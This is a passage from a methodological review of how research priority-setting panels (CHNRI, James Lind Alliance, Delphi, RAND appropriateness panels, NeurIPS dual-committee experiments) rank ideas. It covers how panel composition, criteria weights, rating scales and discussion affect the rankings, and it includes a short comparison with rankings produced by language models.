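In *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, Manyara and colleagues cite this result to support their suggestion of 20 to 30 people per group, arguing that groups mostly agree. Davies and colleagues instead used the same data to call for equal representation of richer and poorer countries at every stage. Their study had no rankings from patients outside the United Kingdom, and no health professionals from poorer countries attended the meeting that settled the final list.

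India's national exercise on maternal, newborn and child health and nutrition had 893 scorers and ranked priorities for the whole country and for three regions. According to Rudan, the priorities differed between regions, although research on delivering care made up about 70% of the top ten ideas in every theme. Rudan doesn't report how many ideas the regional lists shared, so we can't compare the regional differences with those from a random split of the scorers.

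A study of 14 countries points towards agreement, but its groups were very small. Peeters, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Setting research priorities around the impact of COVID-19 control measures*, asked 29 people with dementia, 110 caregivers and 117 professionals which of 38 topics mattered most. Each respondent chose up to ten, then a top three. The lists overlapped so much across countries and roles that the researchers merged them into one list of 12 priorities. They noted exceptions, such as money worries, which ranked high in India, Nigeria and South Africa, and changes in diet or appetite, which ranked high in Ecuador, Nepal, Nigeria and Peru.

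At the country level, both the overlap and the exceptions are weak evidence. Colombia had six respondents, who could cast at most 78 votes between them, or about two per topic. Respondents' roles also differed by country. All six Colombians were professionals, as were 21 of Ecuador's 25 respondents, while 15 of Chile's 17 were caregivers. Eight of the 14 countries had no respondents with dementia. A difference between Ecuador and Chile could therefore be a difference between professionals and caregivers. Peeters and colleagues argue that the consistency shows they had reached saturation, but a national list based on six people could resemble the others or differ from them largely by luck.

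### Conservation opinions that cut across professions

*Policymakers' and Scientists' Ranks of Research Priorities for Resource-Management Policy* (Rudd and Fleishman, 2014) used best-worst scaling to rank 40 research questions about managing natural resources in the United States. Each of the 602 respondents saw 24 sets of four questions and picked the most and least useful to policy in each set. A statistical model turned these choices into scores that add up to 100, so the average score is 2.5. The top question, on how much water people and ecosystems will need over the next century, scored 5.3, and the bottom one scored 0.5.

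Rudd and Fleishman found no significant difference in research priorities between 279 academic and government scientists and 186 federal and state policymakers (p = 0.11), although many people in the field assume that the two groups want different research. Age, sex, education and years of experience made no significant difference either.

Rudd and Fleishman used latent-class analysis, which groups people who answer alike, and found eight groups of 51 to 114 respondents. Scientists and policymakers were spread over the eight groups in similar proportions, but the groups scored some questions differently. One group gave a question about toxic chemicals a score of 3.18, while another gave it 0.56. The groups' scores for a question about how animal and plant populations respond to several stresses at once ranged from 0.68 to 3.59.

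The comparison of professions shows little about the top of the list because of how the groups were built. The model assumes that, within a group, a person's answers to different questions are independent. Most questions broke this assumption, so Rudd and Fleishman removed 33 of the 40 one at a time. Seven remained, and six of them ranked 25th or lower. The test then compared how each profession's members were distributed over groups defined by these seven questions. The four highest-ranked questions weren't in the model, and the finding that people disagree mainly about low-ranked questions partly reflects which questions were kept. The one remaining high-ranked question, on the effects of new energy sources, scored above average in all eight groups.

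There are other reasons for caution. People could forward the survey, so the response rate is unknown, and 884 people started it without finishing. Rudd and Fleishman think strong self-selection is unlikely because the respondents came from so many disciplines and institutions. They also suggest that scientists and policymakers agreed because the 40 questions came from an earlier joint exercise designed to find questions useful to policy. A list already filtered this way should produce less disagreement than an unfiltered one. Respondents also proposed 193 questions of their own, 60 of which covered topics missing from the original 40.

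A question on ocean acidification ranked 20th of the 40 American questions in this survey, but 592 coastal scientists from 91 countries ranked it second. Much of the gap may come from the different lists rather than from who ranked them, because the coastal scientists were ranking only coastal questions. Five of the 40 American questions mention coasts, oceans, fisheries or marine reserves, and acidification came third among those five.

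Organisers cannot balance groups like these eight with quotas for scientists and policymakers, because job titles do not predict who belongs to which group. Such groups make a panel lean only when recruitment reaches some of them more easily than others. Otherwise their disagreements are part of σ², and a larger panel helps. The smallest group made up 8.5% of the respondents, so a random panel of 15 would have about a one in four chance of including nobody from it. For a panel of 50, the chance is about 1%.

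### Searching for factions among the scorers

Organisers of recent CHNRI exercises look for factions directly. Rudan credits the researchers Peige Song and Yajie Zhu with introducing hierarchical clustering for this purpose. The procedure starts with each scorer as a separate cluster and measures how much each pair of scorers' answers differ. It then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters and recalculates the distances until only one cluster remains. The merges form a tree, in which a faction appears as a large branch that joins the others late.

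Ahn and colleagues clustered their 34 scorers on the overall scores and on each criterion, saw no clear pattern, and concluded that no subgroup had undue influence. But two halves of the panel scored at visibly different levels and were far apart on at least one idea. A method that missed this could also miss subtler factions. Clustering on raw answers may also confuse generosity with preference, since two generous scorers look alike even if they favour different ideas. Subtracting each scorer's average first would leave only their preferences.

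Even a perfect search for factions can find only those whose members took part.

### Patients, clinicians and funders

The evidence on patients and clinicians, who are often cited as groups with different priorities, mostly compares their priorities with actual research rather than with each other. Levelink, Voigt‐Barbarowicz and Brütt (2020), in *Priorities of patients, caregivers and health‐care professionals for health research*, reviewed 34 priority lists, half of them from James Lind Alliance partnerships. Only 25 of the 331 priorities (under 8%) concerned medication, while actual research concentrates on drugs. An earlier review of 14 partnerships, which they cite, found that 18% of priorities concerned drugs, vaccines and similar products, and about 60% concerned areas such as education, the organisation of services, and psychological or physical therapy.

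These reviews show a mismatch between what joint panels ask for and what researchers study. They don't show whether patients and clinicians would have produced different lists separately, because the partnerships combine both groups in one process and Levelink and colleagues pooled the results. A panel of clinicians alone might have asked for much the same things.

Funders' views often differed from those of researchers, according to Rudan, who took part in a WHO consultation in 2009. Sixteen representatives of funding agencies ranked the researchers' top ten priorities for each of five causes of child death by how likely their agencies were to fund them. The average ranks ran from 3.7 to 7.2, close to the range of about 3.9 to 7.1 that random ranking would typically produce. The funders may therefore have disagreed with one another as much as with the researchers. The exercise also could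 not show any larger disagreement with the researchers, because the funders ranked only the researchers' top priorities.

### Whom a panel has to represent

Defenders of the CHNRI method reply that critics expect a panel to represent the wrong population. For *Research priorities to reduce the impact of COVID-19*, Polašek, Wazny and colleagues (2022) invited 642 members of the International Society of Global Health, and 52 scored the list. Polašek and colleagues argue that the 52 should represent the whole community of global health researchers rather than the society's members, who are themselves a small, self-selected group. They concede that no recruitment method can easily guarantee this, but they consider CHNRI "not too sensitive to the composition of the group" if the scorers have independent knowledge and are motivated.

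The first half of this reply is sound, because a panel can lean only relative to some population, and someone has to decide whose opinion the ranking should estimate. Rudan would limit scoring to experts, citing the experiments with factual questions, and would let funders and the public influence the weights of the criteria instead. On this view, adding patients to a panel of scientists makes it lean, though people who think patients are the best judges of what matters would say it leans without them.

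The second half rests on weaker evidence. Polašek and colleagues support it with the simulation by Yoshida and colleagues, which redrew scorers from one panel and so didn't test a different kind of panel. In the part of the study that did compare different kinds of people, the two income groups shared only 8 of their top 20 ideas. Polašek and colleagues also repeat the argument that no single scorer has much influence (less than 2% of the result in a panel of 52). But a group of people who score alike can have a lot of influence. In their exercise, 27 of the 52 scorers came from low- or middle-income countries, a better balance than in many panels. However, all 52 were recruited through the same society, whose members were mostly people who had published as lead or senior authors in leading journals. Any bias from this selection would have remained even if every member had replied, although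 chance error would have almost disappeared.

Yoshida and colleagues suggest learning about the people who don't reply by comparing experts who scored at the first request with those who scored only after reminders. If the late scorers rank ideas differently from the prompt ones, the people who never answered may differ even more. This comparison would also need a random-split benchmark, since late scorers are usually few.

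## The view that the method shapes the ranking

This view holds that the organisers settle much of the result before scoring begins, when they decide how finely to divide the list, which criteria to apply, what kinds of answer to allow and whether the scorers will meet, and that the same panel would have ranked the ideas differently under another procedure. The view is hard to test because exercises that use different methods nearly always use different people too. In the few studies that change only the method, the effects on the order of the list are mostly modest. The large differences come from comparisons in which the panel, the country or the purpose also changed.

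### Splitting and merging ideas

*Scottish priorities for dementia and brain health research* (Lunter, Henry and colleagues, 2026) describes Scotland's 2025 priority-setting exercise, which collected 2,677 questions, nearly all from a survey of 706 people. The researchers cut these to 142 before the first vote by merging duplicates and removing questions that were out of scope or that research had already answered.

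How much merging similar questions matters depends on how people vote. When each voter picks ten questions, supporters may split their votes among three similar questions, and all three may miss the top ten, although one merged question would have got in. When scorers rate every idea separately, as in the CHNRI method, similar ideas don't split votes and can all rank highly. In the traditional medicine exercise by Ahn and colleagues, diabetes came first, blood fats fourth and metabolic syndrome, which combines problems of both kinds, fifth. If the organisers had merged the three, two other topics would have entered the top ten.

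*Top research priorities for preterm birth* (Oliver, Uhm and colleagues, 2019) describes a James Lind Alliance partnership in the UK and Ireland that merged questions late in the process. Its workshop combined two questions about emotional support and bonding, which had come 25th and 28th in a public vote, and the combined question finished ninth. The merger may have helped, but so may the day the participants spent discussing the list.

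The partnership's steering group had already done some ranking. It found 540 possible questions in published reviews and guidelines, each member picked 60, and only the 52 questions with at least three supporters went further. Later voters could not bring back the other 90%, however many took part.

### Criteria and weights

An idea's rank can depend heavily on the criterion. In the pandemic exercise by Song and colleagues, a study of whether WHO's preparedness checklist works for poorer countries ranked third of 163 ideas on feasibility and 117th overall. In the traditional medicine exercise, herb-drug interactions in older patients ranked first on feasibility, 15th on equity and second overall.

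Averaging over five criteria dampens these differences. If we drop equity from the scores of the pandemic exercise's top 20 and average the other four criteria, the first ten ideas still rank above the other ten, but the order within the first ten changes. Better surveillance rises from third to first, and support from international organisations falls from second to sixth. This recalculation can't show whether an idea from outside the top 20 with a poor equity score would also have moved up.

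Changing the weights is a milder version of the same choice, since dropping a criterion means giving it a weight of zero. *Setting research priorities to reduce global mortality from preterm birth* (Bahl, Martines and colleagues, 2012) reports a WHO exercise that used the CHNRI method, with weights from a poll of stakeholders. In 2007–08, 21 researchers scored 82 questions. The table shows how the top eight questions would rank among themselves with equal weights, and with the weights from a British exercise on depression.

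| Question | WHO's weights | Equal weights | Depression weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding low-weight babies born at home | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Better care in health facilities | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Home care practices and what hinders them | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Wider use of steroids in preterm labour | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Starting breastfeeding early | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Better access to hospital care | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Criteria for sending babies to hospital | 7 | 6 | 5 |
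| Better umbilical cord care | 8 | 7 | 8 |

No question moves more than three places. The published criterion scores are whole numbers, so rounding may explain some of the swaps between neighbouring questions, and a question from further down the list might have joined these eight.

The depression weights come from *Setting national research priorities for difficult-to-treat depression in the UK between 2021-2026*, in which 25 people, mostly patients and carers, ranked the five criteria. Each weight is the criterion's average points divided by 3, the average each would have if all five were valued equally. Effectiveness got a weight of 1.36, impact on health 1.33 and answerability 0.61. In *Application of the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) methodology*, on cholera, 40 stakeholders each divided 100 points among the criteria, and answerability got a weight of 0.79.

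The weights in *Research priorities in maternal and neonatal health in Africa* appear to favour answerability (1.10) over reducing disease (0.66). But the 42 stakeholders ranked the criteria from 1 for the most important to 4 for the least. Dividing the average ranks by 2.5 without reversing them would give the lowest weight to the most important criterion, so reducing disease could be what the stakeholders valued most.

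Stakeholder groups also favour different criteria. Yoshida and colleagues report that funders and politicians favour reducing disease, programme managers favour deliverability, industry favours effectiveness, and the public favours equity and ethics. In practice these differences seldom affect the rankings, because more than 75% of CHNRI exercises did not involve stakeholders (Wazny, Ravenscroft and colleagues, 2019, *Setting weights for fifteen CHNRI criteria at the global and regional level*).

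### Rating scales and forced choices

*Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies* (Lange, Kopkow and colleagues, 2020) is the cleanest test of method because the same people used every scale. In Germany, 87 patients awaiting knee replacements rated 19 treatment goals, such as less pain or climbing stairs, on scales of three, five and nine points, with the scales in random order. A goal passed if at least 75% of patients put it in the top category.

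Fourteen goals passed on the three-point scale, six on the five-point scale and 15 on the nine-point scale. This is probably mainly because the top category covered 7, 8 and 9 on the nine-point scale but only "very important" on the five-point scale.

The order of the goals changed far less. When the goals are ranked by the share of patients who chose the top category, the three-point and five-point rankings correlate at 0.87. The patients also repeated the survey within two weeks, and the three-point rankings from the two occasions correlate at 0.97, so changing the scale altered the order more than the patients' ordinary inconsistency did. Implant survival, for instance, was joint 12th on one scale and joint fifth on the other. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a scoping review, cites this experiment as a sign that scales of different lengths give different end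 results. This is a serious problem for surveys that keep every item above a threshold, but less so for exercises that publish a ranking.

Rating can also give a different order from forced choice, such as the best-worst scaling Rudd and Fleishman used. The Scottish exercise used rating first and then forced choice. In the first round, 242 people marked each of the 142 questions "keep" (1), "neutral" (0.5) or "take out" (0), and the 50 with the highest averages went through to the second round. There, 252 people each ranked their ten favourites, with 10 points for the first and 1 for the tenth.

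Suppose three of ten people rank question X first and nobody else lists it, while all ten rank question Y eighth. If first place earns 10 points and eighth place earns 3, both questions get 30 points. Now suppose the same people rate each question instead, giving 1 if they want to keep it and 0.5 if they are neutral. With three people in favour of X, seven neutral about it and all ten in favour of Y, X would average 0.65 and Y 1.00. Averaged ratings favour ideas with broad, mild support, while ballots with few picks leave more room for ideas that a minority strongly supports.

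This may have hurt the youngest Scottish voters. Four of the top ten questions among the 24 people under 40 missed the overall top 50 and never reached the second round. Some of this is chance with so few voters, but Lunter and colleagues conclude that people under 40 seem to have different priorities.

### Feedback between Delphi rounds

In a Delphi survey, the organisers also decide whose answers the participants see. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, tested the effect of this choice in surveys on colorectal cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and oesophageal cancer surgery. Patients and health professionals rated items from 1 to 9. Before the second round, a random half saw only their own group's scores, and the rest saw both groups' scores. An item stayed on the list if at least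 70% rated it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rated it 1 to 3.

The two kinds of feedback led to different decisions on 3% to 22% of items. The highest figure, 10 of 46 items, comes from the colorectal patients, with only 42 in one arm and 44 in the other. Groups this small would reach different decisions on some items even with identical feedback, because a few people can push an item across the 70% line. Brookes and colleagues also tested each item for a difference in second-round scores, and about 5% of items should differ by chance. In the breast study 3% differed. In the cancer studies the figure was 7% to 11% for three of the four groups and 19% for the oesophageal professionals.

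Feedback had a more consistent effect on agreement between the groups, raising it in all three studies. Patients and professionals made the same decision on 65%, 82% and 65% of items when they saw only their own group's scores, and on 74%, 94% and 78% when they saw both groups' scores. For example, patients had rated passing blood after colorectal surgery much higher than professionals had. Of the patients who saw only other patients' scores, 79% called it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' scores.

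The format can also change who stays on the panel. *COHESION*, a project on outcomes for newborns with brain injury, randomised participants between a Delphi survey in rounds and a real-time version. The survey in rounds was completed by 54% of its participants and the real-time version by 83%, so any difference between the resulting lists would partly reflect who stayed on each panel.

### From a public vote to a workshop

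The preterm birth partnership published both its public vote and the order its workshop agreed on. In the vote, 507 people each picked ten of 104 questions. Thirty questions went to a workshop of 13 parents or adults born preterm and 21 health professionals. Four small groups first ranked the questions separately, and their top priorities varied considerably. Three newly mixed groups then revised the combined ranking, and the whole workshop debated and settled the final order.

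Six of the public's top ten questions stayed in the workshop's top ten. With the 29 questions that remained after the merger, chance alone would give between three and four on average. The rank correlation over all 29 is about 0.50, much lower than the correlation between the two rating scales. The question of how stress, trauma and physical work contribute to preterm birth fell from third place to 18th, and the question of how to predict whether a woman's next baby will also be preterm fell from fourth to 26th. The question about the best treatment for life-threatening lung damage rose from 20th to fourth.

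This is weaker evidence than it looks that discussion reshapes a ranking, because the panel changed along with the method. Fewer obstetricians came than the organisers had expected. All four questions that dropped out of the public's top ten concern pregnancy, the obstetricians' field, while three of the four that replaced them concern babies after birth. Oliver and colleagues blame an imbalance between obstetricians and neonatologists (specialists in newborn care), and also think that parents struggled to be heard in the large group. The lists support the second explanation only in part. The two questions that fell furthest were the second and third choices of voters affected by preterm birth, yet the workshop's top ten still shared six questions with those voters' top ten and only four with the health professionals'.

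In discussion, the participants agreed on the first seven questions, agreed less on the next three, and disagreed about places 10 to 20. When time ran short, they published a top 15 instead of a top ten.

### Fields ranked more than once

WHO's preterm ranking has little in common with the partnership's. The two overlap mainly on feeding and the prevention of infection. WHO's top eight questions are mostly about getting existing care to small babies, starting with how to find those born at home, and none is about preventing preterm birth, which came first in both the partnership's vote and its workshop. But the method was not the only difference. A British parent would be unlikely to ask how to find small babies born at home. WHO's panel was 21 researchers looking for quick ways to reduce child deaths worldwide by 2015, while the partnership consulted families and clinicians in two rich countries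 about six years later.

*Comparing international dementia research priorities* (Logan, Leitch and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten priority-setting exercises, which had 1,179 participants and produced 147 priorities in total. Three exercises used the James Lind Alliance's approach or an adaptation of it, two used the CHNRI method, two used Delphi surveys, and the rest used questionnaires or focus groups. A quarter of the priorities concerned caregivers, 24% concerned support for people with dementia, and 14% concerned drugs and other treatments. Only two concerned prevention.

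These percentages depend on the length of each list. Fifteen people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland produced 49 priorities, a third of the total, while 469 people in Scotland produced four. Logan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest taking a fixed number, such as a top ten, from each exercise. They also note that the two panels dominated by researchers and clinicians ranked caregivers first, as the patients and carers tended to do.

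Scotland's 2025 list looks very different, because nine of its 20 questions are about keeping the brain healthy and only one is about caregivers' needs. The scope explains much of this, since the organisers asked about brain health as well as dementia. The voters also differed, as members of the public with an interest in brain health were the largest group in the final round (41%), whereas 68% of participants in the review were patients or carers. The Scottish exercise also came after new drugs and diagnostic tests had changed dementia care.

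The dementia half of the Scottish list is much closer to earlier lists. Earlier diagnosis came first, as it had in Scotland's previous exercise in 2011, which used a different method. Living independently, care in advanced dementia and support for caregivers came fifth, sixth and seventh, and all three were priorities in the 2015 British partnership. These matches suggest that some priorities persist despite a change of method and a gap of ten years or more, although the wording is broad enough to make matches easy to find.

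The Scottish questions changed order when different people scored them on different criteria. Seventeen experts rated the final 20 for feasibility, novelty and three kinds of impact. In their ratings, the question of what Scotland can learn from other countries came joint second among the dementia questions, after coming tenth in the public vote.

A list may also change because researchers have acted on it. Clinicians in children's emergency medicine in the UK and Ireland published a ranking in 2015. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that studies had addressed most of its priorities by the time the clinicians drew up a new one with patients and families.

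### Why published lists are hard to line up

Terry, Charles and colleagues (2018), in *An analysis of research priority-setting at the World Health Organization*, collected 2,145 priorities on 73 health topics from 116 documents that WHO headquarters had published since 2002. Expert consultation contributed to 86% of the priorities and was the only method used for 26%. Only 30 priorities came from the CHNRI method and 107 from Delphi surveys. The documents described no method for 10% of the priorities.

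The lists differ in length and level of detail. An influenza agenda has more than 100 priorities, and a document on transgender people and HIV has fewer than ten. One priority is new drugs against parasitic flukes, while another is oral rabies vaccines that work better in raccoons, mongooses and skunks and are safe for other species. Researchers cannot calculate a rank correlation or the overlap between top-ranked priorities from items like these.

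Terry and colleagues sorted the priorities by type of research and found that 43% concerned putting treatments and policies into practice. Sorting by type allows comparison across topics, but it loses the ranking, and two lists with no idea in common can have the same mix of types. It also takes judgement. Terry and colleagues class a question about better criteria for sending small babies to hospital as implementation research, whereas Bahl and colleagues, whose list includes the same question, class it as epidemiology. When two researchers on the dementia review sorted its 147 priorities into eight themes, they initially agreed on 83%.

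### Expert lists beside language-model lists

Two CHNRI teams have compared their rankings with lists from language models. In July 2023, Song and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 to list the greatest research priorities for pandemic preparedness in order of importance. It listed 14 broad themes. The team matched 13 of them to priorities in the experts' top 20, and surveillance ranked third on both lists. They concluded that the output helped to confirm the experts' priorities.

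This is weak confirmation. Themes such as "Public Health Infrastructure and Response" would match something on almost any list, and the team did not check how many of the 14 would also match the experts' bottom 20. The matches are also loose. ChatGPT's first theme was developing vaccines and approving them faster, while the experts' first idea was scaling up production in poorer countries.

In March 2025, Ahn and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Grok 3 for the top ten priorities in traditional medicine. The lists again shared efficacy, safety and chronic disease with the experts' list, but none included exercise to prevent frailty, which the experts ranked third. Grok's second and third priorities were training and more funding, which are not research questions.

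Newer models have replaced these, but a better model would not fix the design. A model asked for ten priorities draws up its own list and ranks it in one step, so its ranking can differ from the experts' either because it would order the ideas differently or because it divided the field differently. If the model instead scored the experts' 163 ideas against the same five criteria, both rankings would cover the same list and could be compared using top-list overlap and rank correlation.

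No CHNRI exercise seems to have been tested in this way yet. *Assessing the feasibility of large language models to identify top research priorities* did the reverse by having nine specialists in a heart treatment rate priorities that ChatGPT and Ernie Bot had proposed. The nearest test is *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, in which İyigün, Dünki and colleagues compared models with an international panel's consensus on what reports of spinal surgery should contain. The models put the items in a similar order to the panel's but, as with the German patients, the cut-off matched less well. The models rated the items too favourably overall, by an amount that depended partly on how the researchers asked, and could not reliably separate the items that the experts endorsed from the contested ones.

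An AI model can also simulate a whole panel. In *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, a pilot study in pathology, the panellists simulated by each model agreed with one another more than real experts did. Panellists simulated by one model have much less reason to disagree than people with different training and experience, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a second human panel would vote.

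Grant applications offer larger tests of models that score a fixed list. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), each model scored every proposal five times and the researchers averaged the results, because earlier work had found that averaging brings models closer to human judgement. A model's agreement with people has to be judged against how well people agree with one another. According to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), the scores of reviewers for British research councils have an average correlation of only 0.24 with one another. The figure is 0.38 for members of the councils' panels, who see only the stronger proposals. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) reports a higher correlation, around 0.6, between models and people on requests for time at large research facilities. Part of that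 correlation may come from how the researchers broke ties, since they ordered proposals with equal model scores by human score and proposals with equal human scores by model score.

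## Whether agreement within one panel predicts agreement with another

The developers of the CHNRI method expect a second panel to agree with the first because samples drawn from the first panel agree with it. Their critics doubt this inference. Estimates based on the published figures show a modest loss of agreement when 45 scorers are replaced by different people of the same kind, and a large loss when there are only 15 or five.

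### A panel and the samples drawn from it

Yoshida and colleagues compared bootstrap samples with the panel of 91 that supplied them. If this panel happened to include too many enthusiasts for breastfeeding research, a question on it might rank 10th when the wider community would have put it 25th. Most samples from the panel would also include too many enthusiasts and rank the question too high. The simulation would count this as agreement, but it would come from an error that a new panel would not repeat.

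Drawing with replacement keeps a sample of 90 from reproducing the panel exactly, but every sample is still centred on the panel's averages, so the comparison doesn't measure the error in those averages.

Studies of grant review have the same limitation. In *Menage a Quoi?*, Snell (2015) used 100 applications to a Canadian fellowship competition, each with nine independent scores. He drew samples of one to 21 scores per application and checked how often adding one more score changed the funding decision. The gains levelled off at about five reviewers, which he called a practical optimum. But each sample contained all the scores of the one before it, so the results show when an extra reviewer stops making much difference, not whether five other reviewers would have funded the same applicants. His data would allow a direct test, because three separate groups of three reviewers had scored each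 application.

### Estimating the agreement between two fresh panels

We can treat each score as the sum of two parts: the average that the whole expert community would give the idea, and the scorer's personal deviation from that average. Let τ² be the variance of the community's averages across ideas, and σ² the variance of the personal deviations. Single-scorer reliability is then

r = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

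Only the ratio of the two variances matters, so we can set σ² to 1. The estimate takes five steps.

1. The averages of 91 scorers vary across ideas with a variance of V = τ² + 1/91. The second term is the panel's own sampling error.
2. A bootstrap sample of 45 reproduces these averages with an extra error of variance 1/45. The panel's own error is part of V, so it counts as something on which the sample and the panel agree.
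3. The correlation between the sample and the panel is therefore √(V / (V + 1/45)).
4. Yoshida and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.95. Squaring it gives V / (V + 1/45) = 0.9025, so V = 0.2057.
5. Subtracting 1/91 (0.0110) leaves τ² = 0.1947, and r = 0.1947 / 1.1947, or about 0.163.

So only about 16% of the variation in one scorer's ratings reflects differences between ideas that the whole community would recognise. Averaging over many scorers makes up for this. The Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of k scorers:

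R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

It works because averaging leaves τ² unchanged and divides σ² by k. With 45 scorers, R is 7.34 / 8.17, or 0.90. The table shows both calculations for other panel sizes.

| Scorers | Bootstrap sample and its own panel of 91 | Two fresh panels of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 45 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 91 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The 0.95 for 45 scorers is correct because the bootstrap roughly estimates how well a panel's ranking correlates with the one the entire community would produce. For a panel of 45, that correlation should be about 0.95 (the square root of 0.90). Two panels usually deviate from the community's ranking in different ways, so they agree with each other less than either agrees with the community. For two new panels to correlate at 0.95, each would need nearly 100 scorers.

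The overlap at the top of the list falls more. Two new panels differ from each other about as much as a bootstrap sample half their size differs from the full panel it was drawn from. Two panels of 45 should therefore share only 12 or 13 of their top 20 ideas, and they would need about 110 scorers each to share 15.

### What the estimate assumes

The estimate above assumes that Yoshida and colleagues compared each sample with the full panel, as their abstract and results describe, but parts of their methods section describe comparisons between samples of the same size. If they compared samples with one another, single-scorer reliability would be about 0.29, and rankings from new panels would correlate at 0.95 with 45 scorers, 0.86 with 15 and 0.67 with five. Random splits of the 91 scorers into two groups of about 45 would show which comparison they made. The two groups' rankings should correlate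 at close to 0.90 if they compared samples with the full panel, and close to 0.95 if they compared samples with one another.

The calculation also treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one. If the scores follow a bell curve, correcting for this raises r from 0.16 to about 0.18 and hardly changes the result for two panels of 45.

A more serious assumption is that both panels come from one population. Suppose one panel comes from Europe and the other from Africa, and the two communities' average opinions correlate at 0.8. Two panels of 45 would then correlate at about 0.72 (0.8 × 0.90), and adding scorers could not raise this above 0.8. The difference between the communities has the same effect as the lean in the earlier error formula. The estimate of 0.90 is therefore a best case for a replication that recruits different kinds of people.

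### Separate panels on the same medical cases

Few people have asked separate panels to rank the same research ideas, but doctors have compared separate panels on a related task. In the appropriateness method, developed by the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles, a panel rates many short clinical scenarios from 1 to 9 by whether the benefits of an operation outweigh its risks. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, set up three panels for each of two procedures: hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. Each panel had nine members from several specialties, chosen at random within each specialty from experts whom professional societies had nominated.

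The heart panels agreed on 94% to 96% of scenarios when judging whether the procedure was inappropriate, and on 92% or 93% when judging whether it was necessary. The hysterectomy panels agreed on 70% to 88% of scenarios when judging whether the procedure was inappropriate. The raw percentages make the panels look more consistent than they were, because most scenarios were not inappropriate. Two panels that each labelled a random 5% of scenarios as inappropriate would still agree on about 90%.

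Kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For judgments of inappropriate use, it was 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels. For judgments of necessary heart procedures, it was 0.83, so the heart panels agreed more on who must have a procedure than on who shouldn't.

Moderate disagreement between panels about scenarios led to large differences in how real patients were classified. When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to people who had already had the operations, the share classed as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, and the share classed as necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that the criteria could help compare populations but should not by themselves decide an individual's care.

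*The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 37 studies and reached a more favourable conclusion. It reports kappas between panels of 0.52 to 0.83 for heart bypass surgery and hysterectomy. This is almost the same as the 1998 range, and Shekelle co-authored the review, so it may add little independent evidence.

Panels of different composition disagreed more systematically. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery* (1999) compared three panels that rated 2,894 scenarios. An all-ophthalmologist panel classed 0.4% of them as overuse, while two mixed-specialty panels, one that met and one that worked by mail, classed 6.6% and 7.3% as overuse. Kappa across the three was 0.53, about the same as for Shekelle's panels, even though the ophthalmologists found far less overuse. Overall agreement can therefore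 hide an effect of panel composition on the items that matter most.

### Two committees for the same conference papers

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment as the conference's programme chairs, re-examined it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the larger 2021 repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Every paper in the 2014 experiment had at least three reviewers per committee, as did nearly every paper in the 2021 one.

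| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by each committee | 43 and 44 | 206 and 195 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Expected in both by chance | 11 | 46 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Correlation between average scores | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. The two experiments gave nearly the same result although submissions grew more than fivefold between them, so the disagreement wasn't specific to one year.

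The 2021 results show how little unanimity may mean. On 24 papers, each committee agreed internally, but one accepted the paper and the other rejected it. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the split decisions to look at the other committee's reviews. In 48% of answers, they said the paper was borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% they said the other committee was right.

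Some of the disagreement may come from how authors replied to reviews. They could reply to both sets, but for 50 papers they replied only to the copy with the higher average score. Only two of these papers were accepted, so this probably explains few of the 203 split decisions.

Agreement fell as the committees became more selective. In 2021 one committee recommended 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that such choices depend on factors besides the reviewers' scores, including how widely a paper will appeal. Loosening the standard had a smaller effect. If the committees had also accepted the papers they rejected but marked as nearly good enough, the other committee would have rejected 43% of accepted papers instead of 51%.

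The 2014 experiment also directly tests whether agreement within a panel predicts agreement between panels. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 review scores from the whole conference. After removing each reviewer's general strictness or generosity, they attributed the remaining variance almost equally to quality that reviewers recognised in common (1.28) and to personal opinion (1.27). One reviewer's reliability is therefore 1.28 / 2.55, or 0.50.

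This 0.50 is the expected correlation between two individual reviewers, so it isn't directly comparable with the correlation of 0.55 between the committees, which is based on averages of at least three reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence nevertheless find the two figures consistent. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages of three reviewers should correlate at 0.75, and the observed 0.55 is about three standard errors lower.

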